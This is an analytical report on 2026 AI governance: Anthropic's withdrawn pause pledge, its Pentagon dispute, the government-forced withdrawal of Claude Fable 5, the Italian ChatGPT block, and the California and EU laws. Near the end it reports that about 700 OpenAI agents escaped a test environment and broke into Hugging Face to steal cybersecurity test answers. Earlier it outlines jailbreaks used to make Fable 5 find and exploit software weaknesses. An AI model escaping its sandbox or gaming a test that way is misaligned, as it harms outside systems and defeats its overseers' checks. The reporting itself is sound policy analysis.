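Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause mainly because it thought pausing alone would backfire. If one developer paused while others continued, the company wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies would no longer be in a position to study safety. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore based its decision on a forecast, without having paused and seen a rival benefit.

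The thresholds had also proved hard to apply. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing a test does not show that a model would help a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

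Anthropic probably could not have put some of the higher safeguards in place on its own. RAND, a research institute, has defined a level of security that would stop the most capable states from stealing a model. It says this level is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be providing such help by this stage, but the American government had become more interested in competitiveness and growth.

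*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives a fuller defence. Holden Karnofsky had hoped in 2023 that companies would commit to conditional pauses. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. In his view, the old design was making the company's safety work worse. He says that he wanted the change for about a year, and that it was not prompted by a sudden rise in danger or new pessimism about regulation.

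Karnofsky expected that within two years Anthropic might well have models that needed protection from state-backed attackers. He saw no way to provide this in time except by pausing, possibly for years, or by imposing security so strict that it had much the same effect. Everyone at Anthropic therefore knew that declaring a model dangerous enough to need such protection could severely damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models fell short of the thresholds, or that safeguards were on track. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he expected the pressure to grow.

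On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully replace an entry-level researcher. It admitted that the possibility was becoming difficult to rule out, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. If the model had reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to show how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later the company removed the threshold. A suspicious reader will conclude that Anthropic dropped the rule because it was about to apply. Karnofsky would say that rules of this kind were corrupting the company's judgement, which could be true even if the suspicious reader is right.

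Karnofsky also denies that a pause by Anthropic alone would have alerted the world. Years may pass between the point where a company can no longer show that a model is safe and the point where it can convince others that the model is dangerous. He thinks that if Anthropic stopped during that period, most people would accuse it of crying wolf, and rivals close behind would see an opportunity. He doesn't rule out a unilateral pause in some future situation, but he doesn't want the company to commit to one in advance.

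He even doubts that the leading developers face a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks at least some of Anthropic's competitors would not want a joint stop. If he is right, helping companies trust one another would not be enough, and a government would have to compel some of them to stop. He partly agrees, writing that "we can't leave this up to the companies".

Karnofsky's argument about distorted judgement is the strongest part of the defence, because it applies to any company that must decide for itself whether it has triggered its own penalty. But Anthropic could also have relieved that pressure by keeping the promise and letting an independent judge decide. Karnofsky is hardly neutral either, since he has family and financial ties to Anthropic. The backfire claim is convenient for a developer that wants to continue, though this doesn't make it false.

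### What critics said

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for its honesty but accused it of breaking a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that people had relied on the policy when deciding how much to support the company. When a sceptic complained that the policy did not say when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, had replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the sceptic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance.

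In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Hubinger answered that he had said the lines were clear, but had never said they would not move. He conceded that people should now have less faith in such policies, because his case for them had depended on governments turning them into law. Habryka replied that nobody has committed to anything if they can change the commitment at any time. He still thought Anthropic was right to abandon the policy, which he considered unworkable from the beginning, but he objected that the company had benefited from people's trust in it.

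Williams and Freund worry more about losing the warning that a pause would have given. They argue that a pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have moved governments to solve the problem of competition. Releasing a model after admitting in a Risk Report that it was unacceptably dangerous would not have the same effect. Neither their argument nor Karnofsky's prediction that people would ignore a pause has been tested. The failure of the 2023 open letter is weak evidence for his prediction, because signing the letter cost nothing, whereas a pause would have cost Anthropic a great deal of money and been much harder to dismiss as publicity.

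Other companies might also use the change to justify weakening their own policies without adding any new reports. Mowshowitz similarly argues that if a company known for caution says stopping isn't a realistic option for anyone, its rivals will find it easier to say the same. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, went well beyond what Anthropic had said in a reaction Mowshowitz collected, writing that racing was now "the right move", including for the safety of most people alive.

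Despite these concerns, Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement to a commitment the company would not keep. But they noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. It could have promised a minimum level of spending on safety, for example, or required its board to approve the release of its most capable models. They also argued that if competition is the real obstacle, the company should campaign harder for regulation.

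### What the promise achieved

Anthropic never paused under the promise, which did not measurably reduce AI development. Before the change, a commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* doubted that the company would wait for sufficient safeguards.

The policy did lead to better safeguards. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic's researchers built classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block material about chemical and biological weapons. Making these reliable required help from many departments with other priorities. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something very like the policy, although he isn't sure it deserved so much of the company's effort.

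Rivals adopted some of the same precautions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so since 2023. Some developers also built classifiers for biological weapons. Anthropic deserves only part of the credit, because many companies promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 to write such frameworks. The frameworks also helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Karnofsky has found that policymakers are much more willing to require what companies already do than anything new.

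One company's precautions spread to companies that had not promised them, which is roughly the reverse of leakage. But developers could adopt the precautions that spread while continuing to train larger models. No law has made the promised pause a requirement, and according to Karnofsky, none has come close.

The case counts against premise 2 of the original argument. Anthropic considered itself unusually careful, yet it decided not to stop, and one of its main reasons was that stopping would help careless developers. If careful developers believe that restraint backfires, they keep going and so don't lose the lead through restraint. The case does not show that unilateral restraint does backfire, because Anthropic never held back long enough for a rival to overtake it.

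### Two limits on military use

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over how a customer could use its models, and did not affect how many it trained. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had fewer restrictions than ordinary customers and could, for instance, use Claude in offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning attacks by weapons that choose their own targets.

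In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which concerned killing without human supervision and surveillance. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out both sides' positions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill people without supervision. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was never written to control. He offered to help the Pentagon switch if it wanted a different supplier.

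Officials objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. As CGTN (2026) reported, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had offered in December to make exceptions if the Pentagon called for permission when it needed one. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but an officer in the middle of an operation would reasonably see it as a veto. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use.

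The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. So the two sides were mainly arguing about who would decide how Claude could be used in future.

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, he threatened either to declare it a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

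Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Congress had created that power mainly to keep foreign saboteurs out of military systems, and the government had never before publicly applied the label to an American company.

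### Who took the work, and on what terms

Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the "all lawful uses" clause for classified work. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break.

OpenAI says it kept much the same limits in a different form. Its contract allows all lawful purposes but rules out mass surveillance of Americans and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said these terms referred to the rules in force when it signed, so a later government could not loosen them by changing the rules. It also said its models would run only in the cloud, with safety systems it controlled and its own security-cleared staff involved. On this basis it claimed stronger protections than Anthropic had ever had. Sam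 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms, and the company opposed the designation of Anthropic. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added more explicit wording on surveillance, and Altman admitted he had rushed the announcement.

In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and much of its messaging lies. He later apologised for the tone. Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting the company.

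On paper, the Pentagon ended up with a less restricted system. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare outright, while OpenAI's prohibit only what existing rules already forbid, and Pentagon policy allows some autonomous weapons after senior officials have reviewed them. In practice the difference may be smaller, or OpenAI's system may even be the more restricted one. Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract, because it could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. If OpenAI really does control its safety systems, it can prevent uses that Anthropic could only object to. Outsiders cannot check this because the work is classified.

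The speed of the replacement supports one part of the backfire argument, that when a careful supplier refuses a customer, the customer can switch almost at once if others have similar products. But it is less clear that the replacement was more dangerous.

### The courts

Hegseth used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which have disagreed.

| Government action | Court | Rulings in 2026 |
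|---|---|---|
| Designation under a military procurement law, with Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans | Federal district court in San Francisco | Suspended on 26 March; struck down on 27 August |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Federal appeals court in Washington | Left in force on 8 April; upheld 2–1 on 25 September |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids. The evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it, contrary to Michael's warning that the company could disable or alter Claude during a war. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a contract, saying "we are very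 close here". She ruled against Anthropic on a claim about the separation of powers, and accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

A majority of the appeals judges in Washington gave the Pentagon's fears much more weight and rejected the claim of retaliation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down and causing an operation to fail. This could happen even if Anthropic had no access to the installed model, because a developer can train a model before delivery to refuse certain tasks. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, had made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He said that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces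 when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order that contractors avoid Anthropic altogether.

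### What the refusal cost

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The wider measures were a bigger threat, and Anthropic told the court that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if they stood. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner with a contract worth millions switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin suspended the measures after a month, so nobody knows how much they would have cost in full. Anthropic's revenue still grew twelvefold in the year to the third quarter.

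This helps to explain why Anthropic could keep its military limits but not its promise to pause. Refusing one customer risked part of its income, though the government then tried to make the consequences much worse. A pause in training would have threatened the entire business and could have lasted for years. Mowshowitz credits the company for its stand against the Pentagon, and the two cases leave him with more hope for a developer that takes a particular stand now than for one that promises to take it later.

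Anthropic also gained some public sympathy. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend, although a burst of downloads is weak evidence of who will build the best models. However, trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment, and a company considering its own limits now knows that the government may punish it for them. This could make developers less careful even if no rival overtakes Anthropic.

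Anthropic stayed at the frontier despite the dispute. On 7 April it announced Mythos, a model it offered for defending computer systems, and news outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying it. On 17 April Amodei held talks with senior White House officials, which the company called productive. Relations worsened again in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

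## Two sudden withdrawals: ChatGPT in Italy and Claude Fable 5

Governments have twice forced a leading AI product off the market almost overnight, first ChatGPT in Italy in spring 2023 and then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the United States in June 2026. Neither government was trying to slow AI development, and both bans ended within a month. But both came without warning and removed one company's product while others stayed on sale, so they serve as natural experiments in what users turn to when a product disappears.

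### The Italian block

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the Garante's reasons: OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, it had no proper legal basis for training on that data, ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people, and nothing kept out children under 13. OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy.

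Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out the terms for lifting the order. OpenAI had until 30 April to carry out seven measures, including a privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. A plan for stricter age checks and a publicity campaign could come later. Chan's *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* (2023) reported that ChatGPT returned on 28 April, so Italians were without it for about four weeks.

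Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), two economists at Monash University, used the block to study how much programmers depended on ChatGPT. For *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, they collected the public activity of more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the block and the four after. Assuming activity in Italy would otherwise have changed by the same amount as in the other countries, any difference is the estimated effect of the block.

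On an average day, about 23% of users recorded any output, and the block did not significantly change this. The estimated effect is a rise of 0.6 percentage points, and the margin of error makes a fall of more than about one point unlikely. But the share of Italians who closed an "issue" (a bug report or a request for a change) on a given day fell by about 0.45 points, from an average of 1.4%.

Surprisingly, less experienced users, defined as those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, were about 10% *more* likely to record some output in the first two working days without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of these users' proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices code with errors they could not recognise, though they admit it may instead have been a distraction. They found no similar pattern when they pretended that the block had started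 a week earlier, or in the week before Easter 2022.

An earlier version of the study, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that the output of Italian developers fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. That figure covers only "releases", finished versions of software that people can download, by the roughly half of the 8,000 users who listed an employer or other organisation. On a normal day about 24 in every 1,000 of these users published a release, and the block reduced this by about 12. Other measures of their output did not change significantly. The larger study that replaced this version found no overall fall, and its finding deserves more weight.

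The 2023 version still provides useful evidence on evasion. Kreitmeir and Raschky combined data from other EU countries to estimate what Italians would have done without the block. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide the country a user is in, were 52 points higher than expected on a 100-point scale. Use of Tor bridges, a harder-to-detect way of hiding one's location, was about 9% higher over the week. Searching for a VPN does not prove that someone used one, and many employers forbid them. But anyone who evaded the block returned to ChatGPT, so this evasion gave no rival an advantage.

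Kreitmeir and Raschky could not measure how many programmers switched to another tool, because GitHub does not record which tools they use. Programmers also had few alternatives. GitHub Copilot, a popular coding assistant, stayed available, but it ran on OpenAI's technology. Kreitmeir and Raschky add that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, although Google had opened Bard only in the United States and Britain. The Italian case therefore shows how people react to losing a product with no close competitor, whereas Anthropic had several close competitors by June 2026.

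### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Access to Mythos 5 was limited to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models, wherever they lived.

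Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute. The model stopped answering just before 10 p.m. in Washington, less than five hours after the company received the order.

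The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable 5 find weaknesses in software, and in one case to show how an attacker could exploit them. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the White House had first asked Dario Amodei to fix or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused.

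Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other models on the market could do the same. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models had found the same weaknesses, and every model Anthropic tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Kimi K2.7 is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the trained parameters and anyone can run it.

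Anthropic had an interest in this claim, but outsiders could check it because the other models were available to anyone. The government's concern also had some independent support. Britain's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak within a few hours of getting access to Fable 5, and in two more days had extended it to some multi-step tasks.

How much danger the ban removed depends on which jailbreak was the threat. If the only problem was the one Amazon reported, the ban achieved almost nothing, because an attacker could get the same help from Kimi K2.7, which nobody can withdraw. If someone was close to unlocking everything the underlying model could do, the ban delayed them, because Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at such work than any other model.

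*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

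In both countries, then, the ban worked as a bargaining tool. The company wanted its customers back, so it accepted conditions within weeks.

### Where Fable 5's users went

Most reports of customers leaving Anthropic are anecdotal. The main exception is a post on a personal blog, *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), which uses data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of competing models. The table shows selected companies' shares of the tokens (words or parts of words) that developers sent to models. GLM is a family of open-weight models from the Beijing company Zhipu.

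| Week in June 2026 | Total tokens | Anthropic | GLM | OpenAI | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 (before Fable 5) | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 12.0% |
| 9–15 (launch and ban) | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 0% | 2.9% | 15.6% |
| 16–22 | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 4.7% | 4.3% | 11.6% |
| 23–29 | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 6.7% | 4.5% | 11.3% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took the 3.1 points that Anthropic lost after the ban. This is doubtful because Zhipu launched a new model, GLM-5.2, the day after Anthropic switched Fable 5 off (Shen, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*). GLM-5.2 cost about a tenth as much as Fable 5 and would probably have attracted plenty of developers without any ban.

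The blog's daily figures support the same conclusion. In the three days after the ban, traffic to the existing GLM model fell from about 63 billion tokens a day to between 36 and 50 billion. Two of those days were a weekend, but the Monday was also below average. Traffic rose sharply only on 16 June, as the new model became widely available. The figures also show that GLM's share in the first two weeks was between 1% and 2%, not zero. MiniMax, a Chinese company that faced no ban, lost 4.3 points over the same fortnight, more than Anthropic.

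The week of 9 June is also an unfair starting point, because excitement over Fable 5 had pushed Anthropic's share up. By the end of June, its share was only 1.5 percentage points lower than in the week before the launch. Total traffic had grown so much that Anthropic was handling over a fifth more tokens than before the launch.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, because they have chosen a service that makes switching easy and had been moving to open-weight models for some time. The investor Tunguz found that such models handled 69% of the OpenRouter traffic he could classify, and that their use jumps whenever a new one comes out. OpenAI has less than 5% of the traffic there, so the platform represents the wider market badly. Customers who buy directly from Anthropic do not appear in the data, and they probably switched less.

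Many users probably stayed with Anthropic. Willison's error message told him to use Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next-best model, which the order did not affect. Anthropic's revenue kept rising quickly in the quarter that began on the day Fable 5 returned, so any lasting loss of customers was small compared with its growth.

The danger of misuse may have risen slightly where people did move to GLM-5.2. Anthropic can watch for attacks on its own servers and improve its filters, as it did in June, but once Zhipu has published a model's parameters, anyone can run a copy without filters. Developers who wanted help with ordinary programming, though, were no threat on either model. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reported that about 100 security experts worried more that the ban took a useful tool from people defending computer systems.

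### Calls for European suppliers

The order alarmed American allies because it did not exempt them. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. A European Commission spokesman said that such measures should not discriminate against partners. The French politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau called the ban a wake-up call and urged Europeans to support home-grown companies such as Mistral AI in Paris.

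These statements were made within two days of the ban and don't show that any hospital or ministry changed supplier. The blog's list of OpenRouter shares by company does not include Mistral. European customers who wanted a replacement that week were more likely to choose another American model or a Chinese one.

### Licensing without a licence

American companies do not legally need the government's permission to release a model. On 2 June, ten days before the ban, Trump signed an executive order directing security agencies to design a secret test of models' hacking abilities. Developers could then volunteer unreleased models for assessment. The order explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing.

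After Fable 5 was withdrawn, cooperating with the government seemed less voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company said this should not become the normal procedure. Officials approved a general release on 8 July, and in early August they reportedly completed the voluntary framework without publishing it.

Critics on the right and the left described the result in almost the same words. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto preapproval regime. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warned that a president could use secret rules to hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's.

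At first it seemed that only Anthropic would face such treatment. Lawfare noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and some people saw the order as revenge for the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Lee (2026) pointed out in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the GPT-5.6 case weakens the revenge explanation.

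Still, the two companies did not get equal treatment. OpenAI received a request before its launch and waited 12 days for a general release. Anthropic received a legal order after its launch and had to withdraw a product that people were already using. If Sacks is right that Amodei had refused a request, Anthropic's own choice explains some of the difference.

The larger inequality is between companies that run models on their own servers and those that publish the weights. Export controls were designed for goods that cross a border, but Fable 5 stayed on American servers and only its answers went abroad. According to Harvard Law Review, it is doubtful that this counts as an export under the existing rules. The government might argue that it does because rivals can train their own models on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. These controls have so far not covered open-weight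 models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, and the US government has no power to approve or delay a release in Beijing.

This uneven coverage gives the backfire claim some support. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that the new practice could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell their models abroad. The practice may also discourage honesty. Anthropic had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, and the security researcher Peter Girnus remarked that a company that calls its product a munition will eventually be taken at its word (quoted in Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). A developer that wants to avoid the same outcome could test its models less thoroughly or publish less about what it finds. Published rules that applied to every developer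 in the country would reduce that incentive, and Anthropic has asked for them.

### Switching models and building them

A developer can switch models by changing a line or two of code, so leakage among users can be high within days when a good substitute exists. But neither ban took chips or researchers from the company it hit or gave any to a rival, although Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to its best models. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 so soon after the order that it must have built the model beforehand.

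Lost customers could eventually affect development, since revenue pays for compute. But Zhipu earns nothing when another company runs its published model, so GLM's share of the traffic overstates Zhipu's income. Investors may matter more, because Zhipu's share price rose after the ban, and a company with more valuable shares can raise money for chips more cheaply.

Researchers could move as well. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China. Their departure would be leakage in development, but he gave no figures, and three weeks was hardly long enough for anyone to arrange a move.

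For a similar reason, short bans are a poor guide to the effects of long ones. Customers who expect a model back soon will put up with a weaker one in the meantime, whereas a permanent ban would make it worth rebuilding their software around a competitor's. But some effects can outlast a ban. Fable 5 returned in less than three weeks, but a European government now knows that Washington can switch off a model its hospitals use, which gives it a reason to fund a European one even if Washington never does it again. This would add a developer years later, and the race models differ on whether an additional developer makes a disaster more likely.

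## AI laws in the European Union and California

California and the European Union have both adopted AI laws since 2024, despite companies' warnings that the laws would drive them away. Legislation is slow enough that companies can spend a year making such warnings, and once a bill passes they have to decide whether to leave. By contrast, the US government made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 within hours, so nobody had time to plan a move.

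Events since then are only a limited test, because these laws mostly require transparency. Developers must explain how they manage risks and report some accidents, but the laws barely limit what they may train. The table compares the two laws with SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that failed. "General-purpose" models, such as GPT or Claude, can do many kinds of task.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | EU AI Act, general-purpose models (duties since August 2025) |
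|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties fall on | Models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million a year | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or others the European Commission designates |
| Main duties | Safety plan, yearly outside audit, ability to shut the model down | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents | Assess and reduce serious risks, document the model, report serious incidents |
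| Power to block a model | Yes, if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm | None | The Commission can keep it off the European market |

### The bill California rejected

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In August he dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury on the industry's advice, according to Bustamante, and both chambers passed the bill by large majorities.

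OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned Wiener that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, said the bill would have put California's place as the global centre of innovation "at tremendous risk". Wiener answered that the bill covered any developer doing business in California. A company that moved to Texas would still have had to obey it unless it gave up its Californian customers.

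Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he did not predict that any would leave. His main objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He wrote that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored how a model was used and would apply strict standards to a large model even when it did something trivial. He did not think California should wait for a catastrophe or leave regulation to the federal government.

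### What California passed instead

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also written by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only makes developers say whether and how they manage such risks. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the legislature had weakened the bill after lobbying by technology companies.

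The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Anthropic earns $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

No leading developer has announced that it is leaving California because of SB 53. Leaving would gain a developer little, since the law defines frontier developers by what they have trained, not where their offices are. Elon Musk's xAI responded to a separate Californian law on disclosing training data by suing the state, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). OpenAI opposed SB 53 but later asked California to make it stricter (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

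The prediction that AI companies would leave California has not come true under SB 53. A company will not move thousands of employees to avoid writing a report that it mostly writes already. But the prediction was originally about SB 1047, which would have required audits and created a power to block releases, and nobody can know how companies would have responded to that.

It is also unclear whether SB 53 has had much effect. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. A state official told legislators that this "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, which mostly covers incidents outside an evaluation. Mission Local also quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's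 privacy committee, as saying it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. But audits and a shutdown switch might not have prevented it, since OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told the company.

New York followed a similar path. In June 2025, its legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have barred the release of models posing certain risks (Carnegie Endowment (2025)). Negotiations with the governor led to a final law that relies on published frameworks and incident reports, much like SB 53. Illinois has adopted a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point, although its publisher, the American Enterprise Institute, usually distrusts regulation.

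### The EU's rules and the companies that refused its code

The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also reduce risks such as cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). These duties apply to anyone who offers a model in the EU, including developers based in the United States or China.

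The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

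Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and the large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed so far (*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

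A company that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the law and has to prove compliance in some other way. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

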